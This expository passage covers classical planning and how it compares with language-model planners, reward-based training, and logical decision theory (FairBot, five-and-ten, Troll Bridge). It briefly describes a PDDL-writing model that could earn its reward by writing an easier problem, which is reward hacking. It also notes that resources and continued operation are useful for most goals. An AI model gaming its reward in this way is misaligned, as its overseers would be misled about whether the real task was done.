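"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. The effect adds two facts and deletes the three marked "not", as in STRIPS.

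Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, use this task, with different block names, as a solved example:

1. Unstack A from B.
2. Put A on the table.
3. Unstack B from C.
4. Stack B on D.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on A.

No plan is shorter, because three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

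Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways and ten in about 59 million, so a planner can't try every arrangement. LAMA, a planner that Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal described in 2010, estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the most promising states first. One of its estimates comes from a simplified task in which actions never delete facts. In that task, the hand still counts as empty while it holds A, so step 2 is unnecessary and five actions are enough.

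The starting state allows only two actions, lifting A or lifting D. The simplified task takes five more actions after lifting A and six after lifting D, because D must go back down before anything can stand on it. The planner therefore continues from the state in which the hand holds A. LAMA also counts landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. One landmark in this task is that the hand holds C. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that combines the same two kinds of estimate in Fast Downward, the planning system that LAMA extends.

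These numbers serve a similar purpose to a game program's value estimates, but LAMA computes them from the action descriptions instead of learning them. A related estimate, computed from the same kind of simplified task, can rank tasks well by the length of their shortest plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), its average rank correlation with that length was 0.93, where 1 means the same order. A neural network that the researchers designed and trained to predict difficulty reached only 0.40.

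A bad estimate can slow LAMA's search, but it can't make an invalid plan valid. To check a plan, a program starts from the initial state and takes the actions in order. It confirms that each action exists and that its precondition holds, then applies the effects. After the last action, it confirms that the goal holds. Without step 2 above, the check would fail at "unstack B from C" because the hand would be full. Checking time grows with the length of the plan, however long the search took. A valid plan is in effect a proof that the actions lead to the goal, given the PDDL description, but the check doesn't test whether that description matches the real blocks.

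### GPT-5 draws level with LAMA

Language models used to be bad at planning problems. PlanBench, a set of tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, includes a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up". Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) note in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* that ordinary language models scored close to zero on it. Early reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before answering, solved 20–30% of the problems.

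Corrêa and colleagues set harder tasks in 2025. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools. LAMA had 30 minutes, one processor core and 8 GiB of memory per task, and stopped at the first plan it found. An independent program, VAL, checked the models' plans.

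The researchers then replaced every name in the files with a random string and reran everything. The table shows tasks solved with the original names before the slash and with random names after it.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 28 / 28 | 21 / 12 | 21 / 28 | 19 / 3 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 18 / 18 | 38 / 33 | 38 / 25 | 33 / 28 |
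| Floortile (paint a floor pattern) | 10 / 10 | 10 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 / 45 | 35 / 28 | 23 / 9 | 27 / 14 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images) | 34 / 34 | 14 / 10 | 6 / 8 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban (push boxes) | 21 / 21 | 15 / 7 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 15 / 15 | 45 / 38 | 30 / 39 | 38 / 34 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 / 33 | 27 / 21 | 22 / 27 | 16 / 9 |
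| All 360 | 204 / 204 | 205 / 152 | 155 / 146 | 157 / 93 |

GPT-5's tie with LAMA depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. Spanner is known to be hard for planners whose estimates ignore deletions, the facts that an action makes false. Each spanner works only once and the agent can't walk back for more, but with deletions ignored, one spanner can tighten every nut. LAMA's estimate therefore does little to favor collecting the others. The rules make it clear that the agent should pick up every spanner on the way, and GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks.

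The models also needed far more resources to run than the planner. Testing GPT-5 cost about $100, or 14 cents a task, and DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

### Newer models and longer plans

In a 2026 revision retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues added newer models and two stronger planners. With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 233. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234 and DecStar 227. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small when each model has a single attempt, but language models scored far lower a few years earlier, and stronger models have come out since the revision.

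Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro only on Blocksworld tasks, but made them very large. In one series, the number of goal blocks rose from 4 to 220. LAMA began to fail or to return needlessly long plans at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro still solved some tasks with more than 100. A*, a search method that here guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit.

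These tasks have a special structure, however. In the main series each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions, and the lowest goal block never has to move. The length of the shortest plan is then

C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, the sum runs over all goal blocks, and n is how many there are. In one task with 50 blocks, the goal is to put a block with seven others on top of it onto a block with three on top. The answer is 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions: clear both blocks, then stack. A short hand-written program could solve every task in the main series this way without any search. LAMA doesn't contain that program because it has to work in any domain. Gemini 3 Pro either worked out the method or remembered it, since Blocksworld is all over the planning literature.

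The length of the model's working fits this explanation. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step of the shortest plan, as one would expect if it went through the blocks one by one. Bohnet and colleagues describe its plans as almost always the shortest possible, but in their series with growing goals, the model solved about 58% of tasks and found a shortest plan for only 21%.

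### What meaningless names can test

LAMA solves exactly the same tasks after renaming, because it uses names only to tell things apart. A model that solves far fewer must have been getting some help from the words. Debnath and colleagues measured this with an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on 40 Blocksworld tasks. They replaced a growing share of the names and left the tasks otherwise identical:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
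|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

With 40 tasks, the small differences mean little, but the overall drop is probably real. The model never refused a task, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold.

A model that does worse on renamed tasks was not necessarily matching words instead of reasoning. A person would probably also make more mistakes if "unstack" became a random string, while still reasoning. Random strings are also long and awkward for a language model to copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much more working on the renamed tasks, and it solved more of them than of the originals in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Spanner. Some of that may be luck, but it isn't what we would expect if the model simply got its answers from the names.

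The score also depends on which new names are used. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. It solved 96% with the normal names and between 5% and 47% with the others. It did worst with words that have a coherent meaning of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest", apparently because those meanings interfered with its reasoning. A low score can therefore result from interference by the new words as well as from the loss of the old ones.

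Success after renaming is also ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the puzzle. One of the 15 sets of names used random strings. With that set, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the names back, using about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that a version of this test was in its training data. They saw no such recognition with the other names. As the model worked, its internal representations of each action became more similar across names. Copying the later representations into an early stage of the model's working raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. This is better evidence than a test score that the model was working out what each action does.

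Renaming also can't show which part of planning a model does badly. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single actions, such as whether an action is possible now, but helped little with questions about which states an agent can ever reach, or about landmarks, which LAMA finds by analysing the task. The test did not include the largest commercial models, which may or may not have the same weakness.

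### A model proposes and a program checks

A language model's plan may be invalid, but checking it takes little computation, so the model can be combined with a program that checks its plans. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues named this arrangement LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The model writes a plan, and one or more checking programs test it. If a test fails, the system adds the error to the model's prompt and asks for another plan. This continues until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

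Suppose a model produces a valid plan 40% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one valid plan in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and the checker will identify it. Real attempts are seldom independent, and repeated attempts don't help a model that never produces a valid plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the checkers make the system sound, meaning that it accepts only valid plans, but its ability to find one depends on the model.

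Checking a plan is often easier than finding one, but Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that this hardly matters for a language model checking its own plans, because the model only retrieves plausible guesses. Although his description of the models is now dated, a separate checker can still guarantee that a plan is valid, which the model's own assessment cannot do.

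Several groups have measured such systems:

- In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues paired OpenAI's o1 models with checkers on five difficult sets of tasks. On the harder graph-colouring problems, success reached as much as 94%.
- *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes and repairs plans in a loop. With three open models it solved 98–100% of its Blocksworld tasks, even when the goal used different words from the action descriptions. It also solved 97–98.5% of 134 simulated household tasks.
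- Debnath and colleagues tried sending easy tasks to Qwen and the rest to a planner. When they judged difficulty only from the structure of the task, the share solved ranged from 23% to 73%. After calibrating one method on 140 of Qwen's past results, they reached 99–100%. The planner alone solved every task, though, so the most that this could save was time or money, and they measured neither.

A language model can also help at an earlier stage. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had a model write a planner's distance estimate as Python code. The model's mistakes slow the search, as LAMA's bad estimates do, but the planner still returns only valid plans.

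*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes training a small model to write problems in PDDL, using feedback from a planner that tries to solve them as a reward. This removes the need for people to write PDDL examples. However, a planner can confirm that a PDDL task has a solution, but it can't check whether it is the task the user described. If solvability were the whole reward, the model could get it by writing an easier problem, which would be reward hacking.

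### What kind of agent a language model makes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats. When it controls tools or a robot, other software carries out some of its text as commands. The model is then a policy that maps situations to actions, normally without constructing a proof or comparing value estimates.

Rewards come in during training. A basic update for a model with weights θ is:

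θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y for prompt x, R is the reward for that output, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of several attempts. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of weight change that makes y more likely. The update makes y more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if its reward is below b. Suppose a single weight sets the odds between two plans, which start out equally likely. Only the first plan passes the checker, so it earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. If b is 0.5 and α is 1, one attempt with either plan raises the probability of the first from 50% to about 56%.

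Once training ends, R and b are no longer used, and only the changed probabilities remain. If the checker's rules then changed so that only the second plan passed, the model would keep proposing the first until someone retrained it or told it about the change. Some training methods also use a network that estimates values, but the finished model usually acts without it. A language model therefore doesn't fit the definition of a value-learning agent, although rewards helped shape it.

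A language model is not a logic-based agent either. Its written reasoning can look like a derivation and may well be correct, but nothing stops the model from writing a step that doesn't follow. The written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what the model has computed. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgements were right 50% of the time.

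Adding software to a language model can make the whole system choose actions more by proof or more by estimated value. With a plan checker, the system acts only on plans that pass a proof-like test. If it instead generates ten answers, scores them with a learned reward model and uses the best one, it chooses by estimated value, and the highest score will tend to be too high for the same reason as in Q-learning.

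### Whether training by reward produces a maximiser

Some researchers expect that enough training by reward will produce an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its internal design. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against a version of this view in 2022. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so training may produce a collection of habits and preferences, each active in certain situations, with no overall quantity that the agent is trying to increase. The usual analogy is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although people want food, company and status, and often use contraception.

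Such a collection need not even have a utility function. Take an agent that cares about speed and safety and accepts a swap only if neither gets worse and at least one improves. Option A has speed 3 and safety 1, option B has speed 1 and safety 3, and option C has speed 2 and safety 1. The agent will exchange C for A, but it won't swap between A and B or between B and C in either direction. If these refusals meant equal utility, A and C would both have the same utility as B, but the agent prefers A to C. Its preferences violate completeness, the axiom that Abel and colleagues also questioned. It still can't lose through a series of swaps, since it accepts none that reduce speed or safety. John Wentworth made this point in 2019 about agents made of several parts that must all agree.

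The reply starts from the fact that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences and doesn't require any calculation. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay for each exchange and end up with what it started with. Training that rewards results should remove such waste, leaving less of it in more capable agents. People might then predict an agent best by identifying its goal and assuming that it will find a good way to achieve it. Many worries about capable agents require only this, because resources and continued operation are useful for most goals, whether or not a utility function describes those goals exactly.

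Saying that an agent behaves like a maximiser is informative only if a fairly simple utility function predicts what the agent will do in new situations. If utility may depend on everything the agent ever does, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the history that happened and 0 to all others.

Bohnet and colleagues' results allow a small test of this, with plan length as the quantity to minimise. In a variant of their tasks, each tower holds two goal blocks, and the simple method of clearing and stacking no longer gives the shortest plan. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of these tasks, but it found a shortest plan for only 10% of them, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. It apparently had a good method for one kind of task and used a worse one elsewhere, which fits Turner's account better than the idea of an agent minimising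 length. But the prompt asked for a correct plan and did not mention length, so a model optimising only for correctness would have had no reason to look for a shorter one.

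## An agent that acts on proofs about its own choice

Like the other logic-based agents described so far, STRIPS had a description of actions such as pushing a box, but not of the program that chose them. This omission does no harm when the task is pushing boxes, because a box ends up in the same place whatever reasoning led to the push. It matters when something in the world depends on how the agent decides, for example when another program reads the agent's source code before dealing with it, or when several copies of the agent are running at once.

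From about 2010, a small group of researchers, several of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, studied what a logic-based agent would do if its theory covered the agent itself. They weren't trying to build a practical program. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost".

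### The agent and its world

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, described the basic agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). The agent is a program A that returns an action. The world is a program U that runs A and returns a utility. Both programs are deterministic, and A has the source code of both.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how this works. There are two closed boxes, and the agent may take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise nothing. If action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both, the world program is:

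```
def U():
    second = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1: return second
    return 1000 + second
```

The agent then does two things:

1. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed length, looking for statements of the form "if A() = a then U() = u".
2. It takes the action a with the highest u it has found.

The proofs are in a theory such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can code any string as a number, so PA can prove facts about programs, including A. Here the code of U is enough to prove that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000, so the agent chooses action 1, taking one box.

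The second of those proofs establishes a statement whose condition, "A() = 2", is false, because the agent returns 1. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000,000,000" is also true. What stops the agent from proving it and taking both boxes?

If the agent found such a proof, it would take both boxes, because a billion is more than a million, and get $1,000. PA would then have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, the agent can't find this proof. It also can't find proofs of two different utilities for action 2, because it could soon derive the billion from that contradiction. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs*, from the same year, concludes that actions the agent won't take look to it like consistent possible worlds, although they aren't.

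### FairBot

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why anyone would want such an agent. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses, a player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is worth one point more whatever the opponent does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. Programs that can read each other's source code can do better. The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. But an extra comment in one copy is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other.

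*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a less strict program, FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, as Slepnev first proved using Löb's theorem. This result is hard to foresee because each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither seems able to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them initially got it wrong, as he had.

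Write □P for the sentence of PA which states that P is provable in PA. Löb's theorem is then:

if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it already proves P, though one might expect it to prove this for every P. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it is false.

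The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. PA proves that ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P".

1. Suppose ψ is provable. PA then proves □ψ → P. It also proves □ψ, because it can check the proof of ψ. So it proves P. PA can follow this reasoning itself, which gives PA ⊢ □ψ → □P.
2. We assumed that PA ⊢ □P → P, so PA ⊢ □ψ → P.
3. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ.
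4. Now that ψ has a proof, PA ⊢ □ψ, and step 2 gives PA ⊢ P.

To apply this to two FairBots, let F be "the first one cooperates" and G "the second one cooperates".

1. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so PA ⊢ □F → G and PA ⊢ □G → F.
2. A proof of "F and G" contains a proof of each, so PA ⊢ □(F ∧ G) → (F ∧ G).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ F ∧ G. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

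This argument depends only on what the programs do when they find a proof, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that they can also use somewhat different theories. But rephrasing the rule can reverse the outcome. Suppose a program cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the three steps above shows that two copies of this program defect against each other.

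FairBot's minor fault is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It searches for this extra proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot, for instance, defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove about itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, derives this result of Kurt Gödel's from Löb's theorem by taking a contradiction for P. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

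All this assumes that a program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version of FairBot searches only proofs of up to k characters, and for this case he proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. The two programs cooperate once k is large enough for the proof of cooperation to fit within the limit. This happens because writing down k takes only about log k characters, so the length of a general proof applied to a particular k grows much more slowly than k does.

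Nobody seems to know how large that is, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for a particular proof system as an open problem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, to check results about bounded programs of this kind. Where a result depends on an unsettled question about proof length, their theorem includes the assumed answer as a condition.

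Agents can also reach the same cooperation in other ways. *acausal normalcy*, an essay on how agents can cooperate without communicating, recommends Payor's Lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, as simpler and more efficient. Levine also describes programs that run the opponent's code and respond to what it does. Two such programs would otherwise simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of acting without simulating the other. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average.

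FairBot's designer decided in advance that a proof that the opponent cooperates is a good reason to cooperate, but Slepnev's agent has to work this out from the utilities. It can do so against an exact copy of itself because both players run A. It proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates.

### Taking 5 when 10 is on offer

The agent in Newcomb's problem collects all the proofs it can find before it chooses. One that acts on the first convincing proof can get even the easiest decision wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, somebody offers the agent either $5 or $10, and its utility is whatever it takes. Suppose it comes across a proof of this statement:

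if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0

Because of this proof, the agent takes the 5. The claim about the 10 is then true only because its premise, that the agent takes the 10, is false. A valid proof that leads an agent to a bad action in this way is called a spurious proof.

Benja Fallenstein first noticed the danger, and in 2012 Slepnev constructed an agent that falls into it, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family of theories to which these agents belong.) His agent gets its proofs from a helper program, Q:

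```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 5: return 5
    return 10
```

A receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a yields u and that not taking a yields at most u, A takes a. Otherwise, A decides in some other way. A proof about what A does with that same proof would have to contain itself, so Slepnev needed Q, a short program that outputs the proof. The proof can refer to Q instead of containing itself, even if the proof is long.

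The construction then runs as follows:

1. Let X be the statement "if A(Q()) = 5 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 5 then U() ≤ 5".
2. Let Q be a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns it.
3. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and passes it to A. The proof is valid, so A takes the 5 and U returns 5. The first half of X is true because taking the 5 did yield 5, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So X is true.
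4. PA can carry out step 3, so PA ⊢ □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ X.
6. Q therefore does find a proof of X, and A takes the 5.

A takes the 5 for the same reason that FairBot cooperates. A proof that 5 is best would make its own conclusion true, as would a proof of cooperation in FairBot's case.

Q is malicious by design, but an ordinary proof search can cause the same failure by accident. Suppose U performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof that 10 is better has to follow that calculation to the end. The spurious proof can skip it, because it only needs the branch in which A takes the 5. A search that looks at short proofs first, which is a sensible way to search, may therefore reach the spurious proof before the genuine one. Slepnev adds that if the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the 5 because of the spurious proof and be right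 by luck.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't help by itself. In a comment on Slepnev's 2010 post, a reader imagines a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent is 99% confident that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and that if it takes action 2 it will get 5, so it takes action 2. Both beliefs are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1, so penalizing false beliefs wouldn't improve the agent.

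### Two repairs

Nesov had thought of a repair in 2011, before Slepnev published his example. It is a rule that the agent must take any action it can prove it won't take. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe. With this rule, the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* works like this:

1. If PA proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
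3. Take the action with the highest u.

Suppose this agent faces the plain five-and-ten problem and PA proves that taking the 10 yields 0. From the code of U, PA also proves that taking the 10 yields 10. Together these imply that the agent doesn't take the 10, so PA proves that too, and step 1 makes the agent take the 10. PA would then have proved a false statement about what the agent does. So if PA proves only truths, it doesn't prove that taking the 10 yields 0, and the agent reaches step 3 and takes the 10. Step 1 is never triggered, but the argument depends on the agent being ready to carry it out.

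The rule also removes the 2010 agent's limit on proof length, which was arbitrary because it had nothing to do with the problem the agent was solving. But the new agent has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. No program can do this in general, so Slepnev gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always do so.

Another repair changes the order of the search. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes an agent that starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. If so, the agent takes that action. If no action passes, it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it runs out of outcomes, it takes the first action in its list.

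Spurious proofs do no harm here. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take action a. A false premise implies anything, so PA also proves that if the agent takes a, it gets the best outcome. The agent looks for proofs about that outcome first, so it will either take a, which would make PA wrong, or take another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. If PA proves only truths, the agent takes the other action and gets the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that some action gets it 10, finds a genuine one, and takes the 10.

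This works only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask it to find the best action for a different program, which always picks "low" from the options "high", "medium" and "low", worth 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that this program never picks "medium", so it also proves that if the program picks "medium", it gets 3. If the agent considers "medium" before "high", it will recommend "medium". The method also fails if PA is too weak to prove what an action leads to, and in a world with chance there may be no definite outcome to prove.

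This agent also needs an oracle if it is written as a program. But Slepnev's slides describe versions written as formulas in provability logic, a simple logic of the □ sign, and a computer can always work out what those versions do. In the slides' first example, an agent says "yes" to an offer if it can prove that saying "yes" leads to chocolate, and otherwise says "no". If the offer is chocolate for "yes", the proof is immediate and the agent says "yes". If the offer is chocolate for "no", a proof that "yes" leads to chocolate would also prove that the agent won't say "yes", yet finding it would make the agent say "yes". So no such proof exists if PA is consistent, and the agent says "no" and gets the chocolate.

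### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats the repaired agents. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying behind is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. In the logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Practically every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, which would make the bridge safe.

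The agent looks for the best provable outcome first. Within PA, it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves "if I cross, I get −10". Suppose also that I cross.
2. My program only crosses if it has found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA then proves two different results of crossing, so it proves that I don't cross. But I do cross, and PA can verify that too. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
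5. So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, then it is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent can also prove that staying behind yields 0, so it stays behind.

The agent is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. This is odd, because it is reasoning as if walking across a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. Its refusal to cross might otherwise be defensible. It can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, and an agent that acts only on proof can't take even a small risk.

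When the agent uses probabilities, its refusal to cross is clearly a mistake. Suppose it maximises expected utility, is certain of whatever it can prove, and crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The zero-probability rule is a form of the chicken rule, and the troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of it. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing looks worse than staying. It would then cross only because of the zero-probability rule, so the bridge would explode. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.

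The argument does not depend on the size of the payoffs. If an explosion loses the agent only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still gains it 10, the agent should cross unless it is more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. It still doesn't cross, because it has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.

The argument assumes that an agent should judge an action by adding "I take this action" to what it knows and seeing what follows. When the agent adds "I cross" in this way, the statement becomes strong evidence against its own reasoning. The argument also needs a form of the chicken rule, which gives the agent a dumb reason to cross. Dropping the rule would let back in spurious proofs, which are a much more common danger than trolls.

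Some readers find the refusal sane. One argued roughly that an agent that crossed must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge would blow up. The reply compares this with chess, where a player has to work out where a move leads before deciding whether it would be mad to make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move only because she would have to be mad to play it, when her only reason for thinking it mad is that she rejects it.

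Making the agent sometimes cross at random doesn't help if the troll counts that as a dumb reason too. An agent that learns from experience but also respects proofs may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. An ordinary reinforcement learner avoids this problem because it doesn't look for proofs. If its first estimate for crossing is high enough, it crosses, gets its reward of 10, and keeps crossing. If the estimate starts low, it crosses only when it explores, gets blown up each time, and learns to stay away, through bad luck rather than any error in its reasoning.

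### Is the agent badly described?

Some critics think that these puzzles come from confusion about what the agent does. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* examines the usual short version, in which the agent runs its own search without a helper program. It disputes the key step, "if it is provable that 5 is better, then the agent takes the 5", because a proof may exist without being the first one the agent finds. If the agent finds a proof that 10 is better earlier in the search, it takes the 10. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier, and in general it can't. One could build an agent that ignores every proof except the bad one, but its failure to take the 10 would then be unsurprising.

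This objection is sound against the short form but weaker against Slepnev's construction, in which Q looks only for the bad proof while A would accept a valid proof for either action. The five-and-ten problem remains a warning that a proof can be valid and still unsafe to act on. A reply to the critic accepts that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable" and that one usually has to alter an agent to cause it.

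The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more basic doubt in *On Functional Decision Theory* about a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that theory, the agent supposes that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one, which is like supposing that 7 is even. Schwarz doesn't see why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose, for example, that it was running a different program, which is false but not contradictory. It would still need to know what else would change, such as whether its copies would be running that program too.

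### Cutting the action loose from its causes

Causal decision theory, the standard theory among philosophers, avoids spurious proofs by evaluating actions through causal interventions. The agent takes a diagram of what causes what, cuts every link leading into its own action, sets the action, and works out the effects. In the five-and-ten problem, setting the action to "take the 10" yields 10, and the agent does not consider what its program would have had to be like. At the troll's bridge, setting the action to "cross" has no effect on whether PA is consistent, so the agent crosses. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) accepts that this is an easy way to pass the test, and that it works for any theory with its own account of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

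But causal interventions fail in the cases for which researchers invented proof-based agents. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Neither program's action causes the other's, so intervening on one doesn't change the other. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, although they were bound to act alike and would have got 2 each by cooperating. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that reasons this way takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

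Many decision theorists accept these results and hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy of oneself, because defecting scores one point more whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein think that a procedure for finding the best action should find the one that earns 2 points. They add that the same disagreement arises when prediction is imperfect. Suppose an agent plays against its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy and cooperate exactly when they expect it to cooperate. An agent that follows causal decision theory still defects, even though it would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 points by cooperating and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 by defecting.

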